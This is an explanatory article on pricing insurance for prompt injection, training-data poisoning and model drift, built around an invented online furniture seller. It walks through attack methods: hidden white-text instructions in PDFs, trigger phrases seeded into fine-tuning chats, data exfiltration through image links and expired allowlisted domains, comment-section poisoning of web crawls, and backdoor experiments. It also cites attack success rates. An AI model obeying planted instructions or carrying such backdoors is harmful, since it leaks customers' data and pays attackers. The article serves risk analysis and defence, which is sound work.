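# Prompt injection, training-data poisoning and model drift as insurable losses

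## What makes an AI failure an insurable loss?

Prompt injection, training-data poisoning and model drift are three causes of financial loss for companies that use AI systems. Prompt injection attacks a system through the text it reads, and poisoning attacks it through the data it learns from. Drift happens without an attacker, when the world changes after training and the model's answers get worse. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured companies against drift since 2018. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat and found the market moving in two directions. Specialist firms have sold AI liability cover since 2025, while other insurers are excluding AI risks from their ordinary policies.

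Larkfield is an imaginary company that sells furniture online, and all its figures are imaginary too. Its AI customer-service agent answers e-mails, looks up orders and can grant refunds of up to $500 without approval. Larkfield rents the underlying language model from a foundation model provider, a company whose general-purpose model is used in many other firms' products. Larkfield trained the model further on four years of its own customer chats. Larkfield is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use.

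A fraudster can poison those chats by talking to Larkfield's staff from dozens of accounts for months before the training run and working one odd phrase into every conversation that ends in a refund. The finished model then refunds whoever types the phrase. A customer can also attach a PDF about a broken table that contains, in white text on a white page, an instruction to refund the order and send over the addresses of the last ten buyers. The agent can also get worse without anyone doing anything wrong. Larkfield starts selling mattresses, whose return rules appear nowhere in the old chats, and the share of refund requests that the agent decides correctly falls from 97% to 91%.

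In each case, Larkfield's accounts may look much the same, with refunds it should not have paid. The cause matters a great deal to an insurer, because a policy covers or excludes losses by their cause, which insurers call a peril.

### The three perils

Prompt injection is an attack in which an AI system treats an attacker's text as an instruction. It is direct when the user types the text and indirect when the text is in a document, web page or e-mail, as in Larkfield's PDF. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces the weakness to the way language models receive data and instructions through one channel, and likens it to SQL injection, an old attack that enters commands into a database through a form field. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains how the two differ. Database engineers can prevent SQL injection by passing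 in text in a way that ensures the database never runs it as a command. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Some risk will probably remain even for a careful deployer, which is one reason to want insurance.

Training-data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. It can worsen the model's overall performance, cause particular errors, or implant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a trigger such as Larkfield's odd phrase appears. An attacker can corrupt the data before the model reaches the deployer. Foundation model providers collect text from across the public internet, which NIST notes makes their models more vulnerable.

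Definitions of prompt injection and data poisoning overlap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, also uses "data poisoning" for corrupting the documents that a finished system looks things up in. NIST describes tampering with outside sources that a system reads while in use as the route for indirect prompt injection. If someone plants an instruction in Larkfield's help pages, two competent experts could therefore give the event different names, so a policy that covers only one of those names should define it. Using "poisoning" only for training data avoids most of the confusion.

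Model drift is a loss of accuracy after deployment, caused by a change since training in the inputs or in the correct answers to them. The mattresses changed the inputs. If Larkfield had instead kept its product range but cut its return period from 60 days to 30, that would also have caused drift, because the same e-mail would now need a different answer.

Injection and poisoning are the work of attackers, who pick the moment and the target and try something else when a defence goes up, so last year's record may be little help in predicting next year's losses. Drift involves no attacker, and Larkfield can measure it by having staff re-check a sample of the agent's decisions every month.

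### What an insurer counts

Frequency is the expected number of losses per policy per year, or per unit of use. Severity is the size of a loss when one occurs. Frequency times severity is the expected loss, the average yearly cost over many years. Exposure is the measure of activity on which the insurer bases the premium. Insurers have usually used revenue or company size. Trout and colleagues call these measures crude, because a firm that occasionally summarises a document with AI may have the same revenue as one that runs fleets of AI customer-service agents. They prefer to measure use directly, and they write expected loss as severity × probability × usage.

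For Larkfield and prompt injection, suppose that the agent handles 500,000 conversations a year and that one in a million leads to a loss. The frequency is then 0.5, or one loss every two years. If the average loss is $40,000, the expected loss is

500,000 × 1/1,000,000 × $40,000 = $20,000 a year.

Larkfield would insure only part of this. The retention is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay beyond that. Suppose the retention is $10,000 and the limit is $200,000, both per loss. (Real policies often cap the total for the year as well.) The $40,000 average could come from nine losses in ten being runs of false refunds that cost $15,000 each, and the tenth being a leak of customer records that costs $265,000.

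| | Size of loss | Larkfield bears | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine refund losses | $15,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| One data leak | $265,000 | $65,000 | $200,000 |
| All ten together | $400,000 | $155,000 | $245,000 |

At this frequency, ten losses take twenty years, so the insurer expects to pay $12,250 a year and must charge a higher premium than that to cover its expenses and uncertainty. The one leak accounts for about four-fifths of the expected payout. The price therefore depends mostly on the rarest event, and an underwriter can learn almost nothing about that event from Larkfield's own history.

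The refunds are a first-party loss, meaning harm to the policyholder's own business. The leak is largely a third-party loss, because the buyers whose addresses were leaked can sue. Insurers often sell the two kinds of cover separately, and a company may have one without the other.

Several firms can be involved in a single policy. The insurer promises to pay claims. A reinsurer takes over part of the insurer's losses in return for a premium, which lets the insurer write larger policies and survive a bad year. A managing general agent (MGA) is a specialist firm that underwrites on an insurer's behalf. It chooses customers, sets terms and sometimes handles claims, while the insurer carries the risk. Leung and colleagues find that MGAs dominate the market for policies that expressly cover AI. They name Armilla, AIUC, Testudo and Vouch, which rely largely on capital from Lloyd's of London, the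 specialist insurance marketplace. Much of the published writing on pricing AI risk comes from firms like these, which know the subject well but also have a product to sell.

### Six tests of insurability

An expected loss on paper does not yet make a risk that anyone should insure. The standard tests go back to Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. Leung and colleagues count eight criteria in it and condense them to six:

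1. The loss happens by chance. From the policyholder's side it is an accident that may or may not come in a given year.
2. The insurer can assess how probable the loss is and how large it would be.
3. Losses are independent of one another, so that good and bad luck average out across many policies. Thousands of companies that rely on one foundation model put this in doubt.
4. The largest possible loss has a bound, and the insurer could survive it.
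5. The premium is one that the customer will pay and the insurer can live on.
6. The loss does not come from an intentional act by the insured. Leung and colleagues include moral hazard here, the tendency to take less care once somebody else bears the cost.

A loss can pass the last test even if an outsider caused it deliberately. Burglary is insurable, for example, and prompt injection and training-data poisoning are no different in this respect.

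Prompt injection meets the test of chance least clearly, because whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on how the deployer has set up the system. Leung and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads content from strangers and can send messages out, a combination that leaves it open to data theft by design. Larkfield's agent has all three properties. Leung and colleagues advise removing one before considering insurance, and they would have underwriters treat the set-up as a condition of cover. Prompt injection still meets the test, because when an attacker will turn up is a matter of luck.

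Poisoning fits the second test least well, because a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears can pass every check an underwriter runs before the policy starts. Leung and colleagues are more optimistic and put poisoning among the perils that substantially meet all six tests, partly because several insurers already quote a price for perils in that group. This reasoning seems hasty, since a quoted price shows that an insurer is willing to sell cover but not that it has assessed the probability correctly.

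Drift strains the sixth test most, because Larkfield can watch its accuracy fall and put off retraining if an insurer will cover the difference. Leung and colleagues again give full marks on all six tests. Trout and colleagues use a slightly different list, which asks whether a loss is definite as to time, place, amount and cause, and drift does worse on that test. The PDF arrived on a particular afternoon, but nobody can name the day the mattresses became a loss, so a policy against drift has to set the date itself, for instance by fixing an accuracy level below which the insurer pays.

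The Geneva Association (2026), a research body funded by insurers, applies Berliner's criteria to generative AI as a whole and is more pessimistic. It counts nine criteria because it separates legal permissibility from public policy. In its summary, three stand out as especially hard to meet: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and information asymmetry, meaning that the customer knows far more about the risk than the insurer does. One result of that asymmetry may appear in its survey, where the firms most interested in cover tend to be heavy users and those that have already had a serious failure. The association finds older AI that sorts or predicts within a narrow task much more insurable.

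The two verdicts differ mostly because they cover different things. Leung and colleagues grade one peril at a time and assume a policy with a limit, which caps the insurer's loss. The Geneva Association grades everything a text-generating system might do, including defamation and copyright infringement, and acknowledges that its grades are subjective. Larkfield could own both a narrow model that scores refund requests for fraud, which an insurer can test against known answers, and an agent that writes to strangers, which is much harder to assess.

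### From failure to paid claim

Suppose the white text in the PDF works and the agent tries to issue a $5,000 refund, but the $500 cap stops it. The AI has failed, but the company has lost no money. A failure becomes a financial loss when the company pays out money, loses income or a third party has a claim for damages against it. The loss is covered if it falls within a policy's wording and exceeds the retention. It becomes a paid claim only after the company reports it and the insurer accepts it.

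The numbers can shrink a great deal along the way. Imagine a hundred companies exactly like Larkfield over one year. Planted instructions make their agents misbehave 2,000 times. In 1,950 cases a cap or an alert employee stops the damage, or the agent has merely sent a silly e-mail. That leaves 50 losses, the 0.5 per company of the earlier sum. Ten of them fall outside the policy wording. Four of the other 40 go unpaid because the company kept no logs and cannot show what happened, and the insurers pay 36 claims. An underwriter who took the 2,000 failures for a loss frequency would put it forty times too high. One who counted only the 36 payments would have the right figure for last year's policies and the wrong one for any policy with broader wording. (The $12,250 was itself too simple, since it assumed that the insurer would pay on every loss.)

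The last step is harder for AI than for a burst pipe. According to Trout and colleagues, an insurer handling a claim checks that the policy covers the loss, works out the amount, and then pays or refuses. With AI agents, the main difficulty is finding out what happened and why. If Larkfield has kept its agent's inputs and outputs, the record will include the hidden text from the PDF. A backdoor leaves no such text, so an investigator would have to go back to the training chats. Drift shows up only as a trend across thousands of decisions. If a policy excludes errors that originate in the foundation model, the investigator may also have to run the same prompts on that model alone to see whether the error recurs. Without records, the insurer has little more than the customer's account as evidence.

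Liability cover allows one exception to this order of events, because it typically pays for legal defence as well as damages. An insurer can therefore spend heavily on a lawsuit over something the AI never did.

Leung and colleagues mark a product as covering a peril if the insurer's public material names the peril or uses words broad enough to include it, but they warn that an actual claim may go differently. Many older policies do not mention AI, and it is debatable whether they would pay. People outside the insurers cannot yet check the advertised cover against claims results, because Armilla and AIUC had sold this cover for less than two policy years when Leung and colleagues wrote, and Munich Re, which has a much longer record, does not publish its losses for the product.

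Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, recalls in Tufts Now that early cyber insurers also lacked reliable loss histories, and that cover became easier to get as incidents accumulated and the data improved a little. She expects past losses to be a weak guide for AI because the technology changes so fast and nobody collects the data in a standard form.

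## How does prompt injection cost a company money?

When a customer writes to Larkfield, the software around the model combines Larkfield's standing instructions, the customer's message, the text of the attached PDF and the order database's results into a single sequence of tokens, which it feeds to the model. The software can add markers to show where each part begins, but these are also tokens, and the model has learned from examples how much weight to give them. The markers make the model less likely to treat a sentence in the PDF as an instruction, but they don't guarantee that it won't.

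Developers cannot simply train models to ignore instructions in the content they read, because deployers need models to follow some of them. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow such instructions. If a customer attaches a letter asking for delivery to a different address, Larkfield wants its agent to act on the letter. The agent therefore has to decide which requests in documents to act on, mostly from their wording, and an attacker chooses the wording of a planted request. Output also varies from run to run, so a planted instruction that fails nine times may work on the tenth.

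Developers have had more success against direct injection. They train a model to rank the deployer's instructions above the user's, so a customer who types a demand to ignore the refund policy will nearly always fail. Indirect injection is harder to stop because the text arrives through a tool that the agent is supposed to use. It can also do more damage, because a direct attacker usually has only their own permissions as a user, while planted text takes effect with the permissions of whoever has the agent read it. If Larkfield's finance director asks an internal assistant to summarise a supplier's brochure, instructions planted in the brochure may let a stranger with no account at Larkfield control what the assistant does with the director's files.

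Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", wants to reserve it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He calls it jailbreaking when users trick a model into saying something embarrassing, and he worries that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as somebody else's problem. DPD, a delivery firm, switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear at them, which was annoying but inexpensive. An underwriter who asks only whether users can make a chatbot misbehave is asking about jailbreaking, which costs less than injection.

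### What an attacker needs

Data theft requires all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send data out. If Larkfield removes the agent's way to send data out, planted text may still confuse the agent, but the customer records won't leave the company.

The channel is also the easiest of the three to overlook, because an agent that cannot send e-mail may still load an image from the web, and the image's address can carry data to whoever owns the server. A link the user clicks can do the same.

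A deployer can assemble the trifecta by accident. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect tools to a model, and Willison warns that it encourages people to mix tools from different makers. For example, a tool that reads sales records and another that opens web pages may each be harmless alone, but neither maker can protect against a combination it never sees. The risk an insurer covers can therefore change in the middle of a policy year because an employee connected another tool.

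Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule and widens it. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. Meta would have a person approve its actions, or use another reliable check. "Changing state" means altering anything outside the conversation, for example by issuing a refund or deleting a file. The rule goes further than Willison's list by covering these changes. Larkfield could close every channel that might leak data and still pay out false refunds, since a false refund requires no stolen data.

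Larkfield's only practical option is to give up C, by having the agent draft refunds and an employee approve them. The agent needs A because customer service has to read messages from people Larkfield doesn't already trust, and it needs B to see the orders. Suppose 40,000 of the 500,000 yearly conversations involve a refund, each approval takes two minutes and staff cost $30 an hour. Approval then takes about 1,330 hours and costs $40,000 a year, twice the $20,000 that Larkfield expects to lose to injection. On these invented figures, Larkfield would do better to let the agent keep issuing refunds and insure the loss, or to have staff approve only the larger refunds.

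Human approval may also stop fewer harmful actions than its cost suggests. Meta concedes that users can click through a warning without reading it. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a test, published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a safety classifier vets the agent's actions in place of a person, would have blocked 89% of these commands. Anthropic sells auto mode, so it has an interest in the result, and paid testers probably care less about a borrowed project than about their own employer's database. Even so, an underwriter should not give much credit to an applicant for answering "yes" to "a human approves all actions".

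### From planted text to invoice

Most costly prompt injections cause both first-party and third-party losses. Trout and colleagues count damage to the policyholder's reputation as a first-party loss.

| What happens | Costs to the deployer itself | Costs through claims by others |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen data | Investigators, lawyers, letters to customers, new passwords and keys, lost business | Customers' lawsuits, regulators' penalties |
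| Unauthorised payment or purchase | The money or goods, bank fees, staff time to trace and reverse payments | Claims from customers whose accounts the agent used |
| Tampered code | Finding and removing the change, a corrected release, idle developers | Clients' clean-up costs, contract penalties, lawsuits |
| Destroyed records | Restoring backups, re-entering what the backups missed, sales lost in the meantime | Claims from clients whose orders or files are gone |

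**Stolen data.** Suppose the PDF gets Larkfield's agent to look up 20,000 customer records and e-mail them out. Larkfield still has its data, so it may notice nothing for some weeks. The bills begin when somebody finds the records for sale. The $265,000 leak in the earlier example could consist of $60,000 for investigators, $45,000 for lawyers, $40,000 for letters at $2 a customer, $30,000 for a call centre and credit monitoring, and $90,000 to settle a lawsuit. The cost of the letters and of the call centre and credit monitoring grows directly with the number of records, and the settlement probably does too. Limiting how many records the agent can look up in one session would therefore reduce the severity of the loss, even if it didn't reduce the frequency.

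**An unauthorised payment or purchase** causes an immediate loss that is easy to count. An attacker who finds wording that works will use it again. In the earlier example, the $15,000 loss consisted of 26 false refunds at the $500 cap, totalling $13,000, and $2,000 of staff time to trace them. The cap limits the size of each refund but not the number, and a limit on the daily total would have stopped the run sooner. How much Larkfield gets back depends on the payment method. A bank can often reverse a card payment, but a bank transfer is harder to recover, and a cryptocurrency payment usually can't be recovered.

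Consumers' personal agents increase this exposure. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send e-mail and buy things through the accounts their owners connect, and Meta's Muse competes with them. Such an agent combines A, B and C by design. Larkfield may then lose money when a customer's agent is attacked. If text planted on a web page makes the agent order six wardrobes, the customer will dispute the charge, and Larkfield bears the delivery and return costs even though its own AI worked correctly.

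**Tampered code.** Larkfield might also publish a small plug-in that other shops use to display its furniture, maintained by a coding agent that reads public bug reports. A planted report leads the agent to add a few harmful lines, a reviewer approves them, and 300 shops install the update. Larkfield's own repair bill may be modest, but the shops have to check their systems, warn their customers and perhaps close for a day, and they will ask Larkfield to cover the cost. Severity grows with the number of shops using the plug-in, so Larkfield's revenue from it, which may be zero, is a poor guide to the potential loss.

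**Destroyed records.** An agent that can update the order database can usually also delete from it. If planted text sets off a mass deletion, the cost depends mostly on how recent Larkfield's backups are, how long a restore takes, and whether the agent could reach the backups too. An attacker may also demand a ransom to return the data. An agent can also clear a database by mistake. The repair costs the same either way, but a policy might cover an attack and exclude an error, so the claim could depend on whether Larkfield kept the text its agent had read.

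### Researchers' findings and real attacks

Security researchers found most of the published cases and reported them to the vendors before any known theft. Willison's 2025 essay lists fourteen cases from April 2023 to February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, but the underlying weakness in the model remained.

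EchoLeak, a flaw that became public in 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Leung and colleagues describe it as "zero-click", meaning that the attack worked without any action by the victim. Staff training, a standard item on cyber insurance questionnaires, does not prevent this kind of attack.

The flaw in Agentforce, an agent product from the sales-software company Salesforce, became public in September 2025. Many companies have a web form where strangers can ask to hear from a salesperson, and Agentforce read what they wrote. Researchers at Noma Security planted instructions in such a form. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, it collected the e-mail addresses of other sales leads and sent them out inside the web address of an image. Salesforce had a list of trusted sites from which its pages could load images,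 but the domain name of one site had expired, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the list and then stopped the agent from generating links to untrusted addresses.

Willison's running log has several more. The dates are those of his reports.

| Date | Product | What an attacker could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Notion 3.0, an office workspace | A client list with revenue figures |
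| November 2025 | Google Antigravity, a coding tool | Code and cloud-service keys |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Cowork | Files that the agent could see |
| May 2026 | Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Files in the user's online storage |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude chat | The user's name, home city and employer |

The Notion attack used a PDF with white text on a white background, like Larkfield's. The Antigravity and Claude Cowork cases resemble Salesforce's, because both products restricted where the agent could send data, but both lists of permitted sites included one that an attacker could use. Antigravity's default list included a public site on which anyone can record incoming traffic, and Claude Cowork's included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker can hold an account. This helps underwriters a little, because a competent engineer can review a list of permitted sites in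 an afternoon, whereas nobody can inspect a model and find the sentence that will make it misbehave.

Flaws like these can cost a deployer money even if no criminal ever used them, because the deployer has to find out whether one did, and it needs records to do that. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), a review of new entries in the public AI Incident Database, includes a separate flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allegedly let users have files summarised without leaving an entry in the audit log, until Microsoft fixed it in August 2025. A company that relied on that log could not have ruled out a theft, and may have had to treat the data as stolen.

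Atherton's review also describes a real attack from 2025, in which criminals tampered with packages of Nx, a widely used set of software development tools. When developers installed the tainted packages, the malware reportedly used their own AI coding agents to find passwords and keys, which it then sent out. The database entry doesn't give a figure for the losses. Insurers might disagree about whether to call the attack prompt injection or ordinary malware, because the attackers got in through a corrupted software package before giving the agents instructions.

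Published financial losses from prompt injection are much rarer than published flaws. In September 2025 Willison told The Economist that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", but that he thought it was only a matter of time. He also predicted that 2026 would bring a disaster for coding agents comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In August 2026 he still hoped to be proved wrong. There are at least two possible explanations for the lack of published losses, and an insurer would price the risk very differently depending on which is true. Vendors may be fixing flaws before criminals find them, or victims may be keeping quiet about losses that no law requires them to report.

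### How often attacks succeed

With so few recorded losses, underwriters look to tests. Developers publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October 2026 figures for GPT-6 Sol: the model withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. One direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, then, and one indirect attack in 35. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's August figures were failure rates of about 0.05% and 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. TechRepublic adds that these percentages are not probabilities of a breach at a real company. (Turning them into a claim frequency takes several more steps, which belong to the discussion of pricing.)

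Anthropic's figures are lower still, at least for coding. The agency Digital Applied (2026) cites Claude Fable 5's system card for an attack success rate of 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario and used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes approach after each failure. In September 2026, Anthropic said its newer model, Mythos 5.1, was its most robust yet on an outside benchmark of indirect injection.

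An attack's success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and compared it with human red-teamers, people who attack a system under agreed conditions to test it. Both attacked the older GPT-5.1 in the same set of indirect-injection scenarios. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. Anyone who judged GPT-5.1 by the human result would have thought it much safer than it was.

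PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is an independent test, though PromptArmor sells AI security and benefits when models look vulnerable. It starts from realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and plants attacks modelled on ones that the firm has found in real products. The attacker's goals include stealing data, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. These are some of the results with five attempts:

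| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the two Gemini models could be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom models is too large for that. A deployer's choice of model can change the rate almost fortyfold. Updating a model can also change the rate substantially, as when Grok's went from 91.4% to 33.3% between two versions. A premium based on the model in use at signing may therefore be far too high or too low within months.

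GPT-5.6 Sol appears both here and in OpenAI's own indirect tests, at 33.3% and 3.77%. PromptArmor's five attempts cannot explain all of that. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, the chance of at least one success in five would be

1 − (1 − 0.0377)⁵ ≈ 17.5%,

which is about half of what PromptArmor found. The rest presumably comes from harder attacks and longer tasks. An underwriter who took one figure rather than the other would put the attack success rate nine times higher or lower for the same model.

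Measured attack success rates vary even more for Claude Opus 5. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its coding agent, Claude Code. The testers ran 72 indirect-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models in auto mode. A month later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported success rates of 60% to 80% against the same model and mode, in a small sample.

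Both results can be right. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3/720, or 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are hardly independent. If they tend to come out alike, the test has effectively sampled only 72 scenarios, and the bound rises to about 3/72, or 4%. That bound applies only to attacks resembling the 72. Somebody who spends a week on a single product can look for attacks unlike these, and needs only one that works. Fixed test sets therefore give some indication of the risk from opportunists who reuse known tricks, but very little of the risk from a patient attacker with a valuable target.

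An attacker can become likely to succeed just by repeating the same kind of attack. With GPT-6 Sol's indirect failure rate of 2.87%, and again assuming that attempts are independent, an attacker has a 13.5% chance of succeeding within five attempts, roughly 50% within 24, and about 95% within 100. Real attempts are not independent. If one copy of a malicious PDF fails, a hundred copies will probably fail too, whereas an attacker who learns from each failure should succeed more often than the formula predicts. It is therefore important for Larkfield to notice the first twenty failures. An agent that reports suspicious documents, combined with a rule that suspends an account after the second report, could reduce loss frequency more than a slightly better model would.

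### Filters and separation

Deployers can add a filter, a second program that scans incoming text or the agent's planned actions for signs of an attack. Vendors often advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks. Willison calls 95% a failing grade in web security, and elsewhere says the same of 99%, because an adversary will keep trying until they find an attack in the 1% that the filter misses.

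That is the right standard for an engineer asking whether a system is secure, but an insurer needs to estimate how much a year of attacks will cost, and even an imperfect filter may reduce that enough to be worth paying for. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the indirect attacks that would have fooled GPT-6 Sol. The success rate falls from 2.87% to about 0.14%, or one in 700. If Larkfield's attackers mostly try one PDF and give up, the filter prevents about 95% of the losses. But if one of them can send a thousand different PDFs, the chance that at least one works is still about 76%. The filter's value therefore depends on who is attacking, and Larkfield's underwriter can only guess at that.

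The alternative is to design the system so that a successful injection can do little damage. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data out. Fixed rules decide which requests to block, so there is no AI making that decision for an attacker to manipulate. Planted text can still get in and distort an answer. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that the mode is not for everyone and reduces functionality somewhat. Willison likes it, and infers that ChatGPT's default settings must offer weaker protection.

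Fixed rules also have gaps. Anthropic had allowed its Claude chat to open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. In July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul showed that the permission to follow links was enough to leak personal details piece by piece. This gap had a definite location, unlike a filter's blind spots, and Anthropic closed that route for good by removing the permission. As a result, Claude can no longer follow links from one page to the next in this way, as people often do when they look something up.

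CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, goes further by separating control from data. Willison called it "a promising new direction". One model receives only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only fill in blanks in the plan. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks it from going anywhere the rules forbid.

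In Larkfield's case the plan might be to take the order number and the fault from the complaint, check them against the return rules, and refund or refuse. The white text asking for other buyers' addresses then has no effect, because no step of the plan looks up other buyers. But a fixed plan also makes the system less flexible. The customer who attached a letter asking for delivery to a different address gets no help either, unless somebody at Larkfield foresaw the request and included it in the plan. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules about which data may go where, and an employee has to handle every exception. These drawbacks seem acceptable for refunds, which follow a few standard patterns. For an assistant that is valuable only because it can deal with whatever comes up in a manager's inbox, they might remove most of the reason for buying it.

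Even a perfect version would leave Larkfield exposed to one kind of loss. A customer could still falsely claim in the PDF that the table arrived broken, and the second model would copy "broken" into the blank. But shops knew how to budget for dishonest claims from customers long before they had AI agents.

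## How does poisoned training data cost a company money?

A prompt injection can cause damage within seconds, while poisoning takes much longer. Larkfield's fraudster spent months planting the odd phrase and gained nothing until the model went live. If the fraudster is then careful, Larkfield may pay false refunds for many more months before anyone notices.

### How bad data gets in

Larkfield's chats are fine-tuning data, the fairly small set of examples a company uses to adapt a finished model to its own work. Anyone who can write to customer service can add to this data.

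Pretraining is the much larger first stage, in which a foundation model provider trains the model on text from the web. An attacker needs no access to the provider at this stage, only to pages that its crawler will collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted under a web page would end up in a training set. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters that remove junk. Multiplying these gives

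0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000, most of which don't accept comments. A bot could manage this, though it would be a lot of work for a person. Graf and colleagues simulated the process without posting anything on real sites, and they acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the defences some sites have against bots.

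Some deliberately bad data has already reached Common Crawl, a public web archive. Opponents of AI run tools that serve crawlers endless junk pages, or text and code that look normal but contain errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 564 documents from such tools in the archive and one junk page in FineWeb, a published training set. In code samples from one service, Poison Fountain, about two-thirds contained invented facts, broken logic or similar defects. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filter for training code, compared with 95.0% of genuine code, because the filter checks a document's form and not whether the code is correct. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the bad data made a commercial model worse.

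A deployer can also download a model that somebody has already corrupted. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false medical facts into a model by altering 1.1% of its weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. The study tested 1,025 false facts, and the model still did well on other biomedical tasks. The attack leaves training data unchanged, so a policy that covers only "corrupted training data" might not pay for it.

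Many systems also consult a store of documents each time they answer, as Larkfield's agent does with the company's help pages. Tampering with these pages is not strictly training-data poisoning, but a false fact planted there can do similar harm. An attacker who plants a false return period of 600 days has poisoned the store, whereas one who plants an instruction to refund everyone who asks has used prompt injection. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* makes a similar distinction, and rates injection as often the more pressing risk for systems that retrieve documents. A poisoned store is cheaper to repair than a poisoned model, because Larkfield can correct the page without retraining. How insurance would treat the event is less clear, since it may look like a cyber intrusion or a technology error, as Leung and colleagues point out.

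### Backdoors: the 250-document experiment

The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs seems to depend a great deal on whether they want to plant a backdoor or cause general damage that affects every user, such as teaching a model that vaccines are dangerous.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document was designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest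 models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would have made large models very hard to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger training set gives no protection, and the attacker has more places to plant those documents.

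Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to Larkfield's situation. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, and the same was true for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Larkfield therefore can't count on four years of data from honest customers to offset the effect of a few dozen dishonest accounts.

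The pretraining result is further from commercial practice than the figure of 250 makes it seem. A model that produces gibberish after a strange phrase is mostly a nuisance, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers put their documents directly into the training set, so they never had to get them past a crawler or a filter. They also did not test whether a backdoor survives realistic post-training, in which a provider turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

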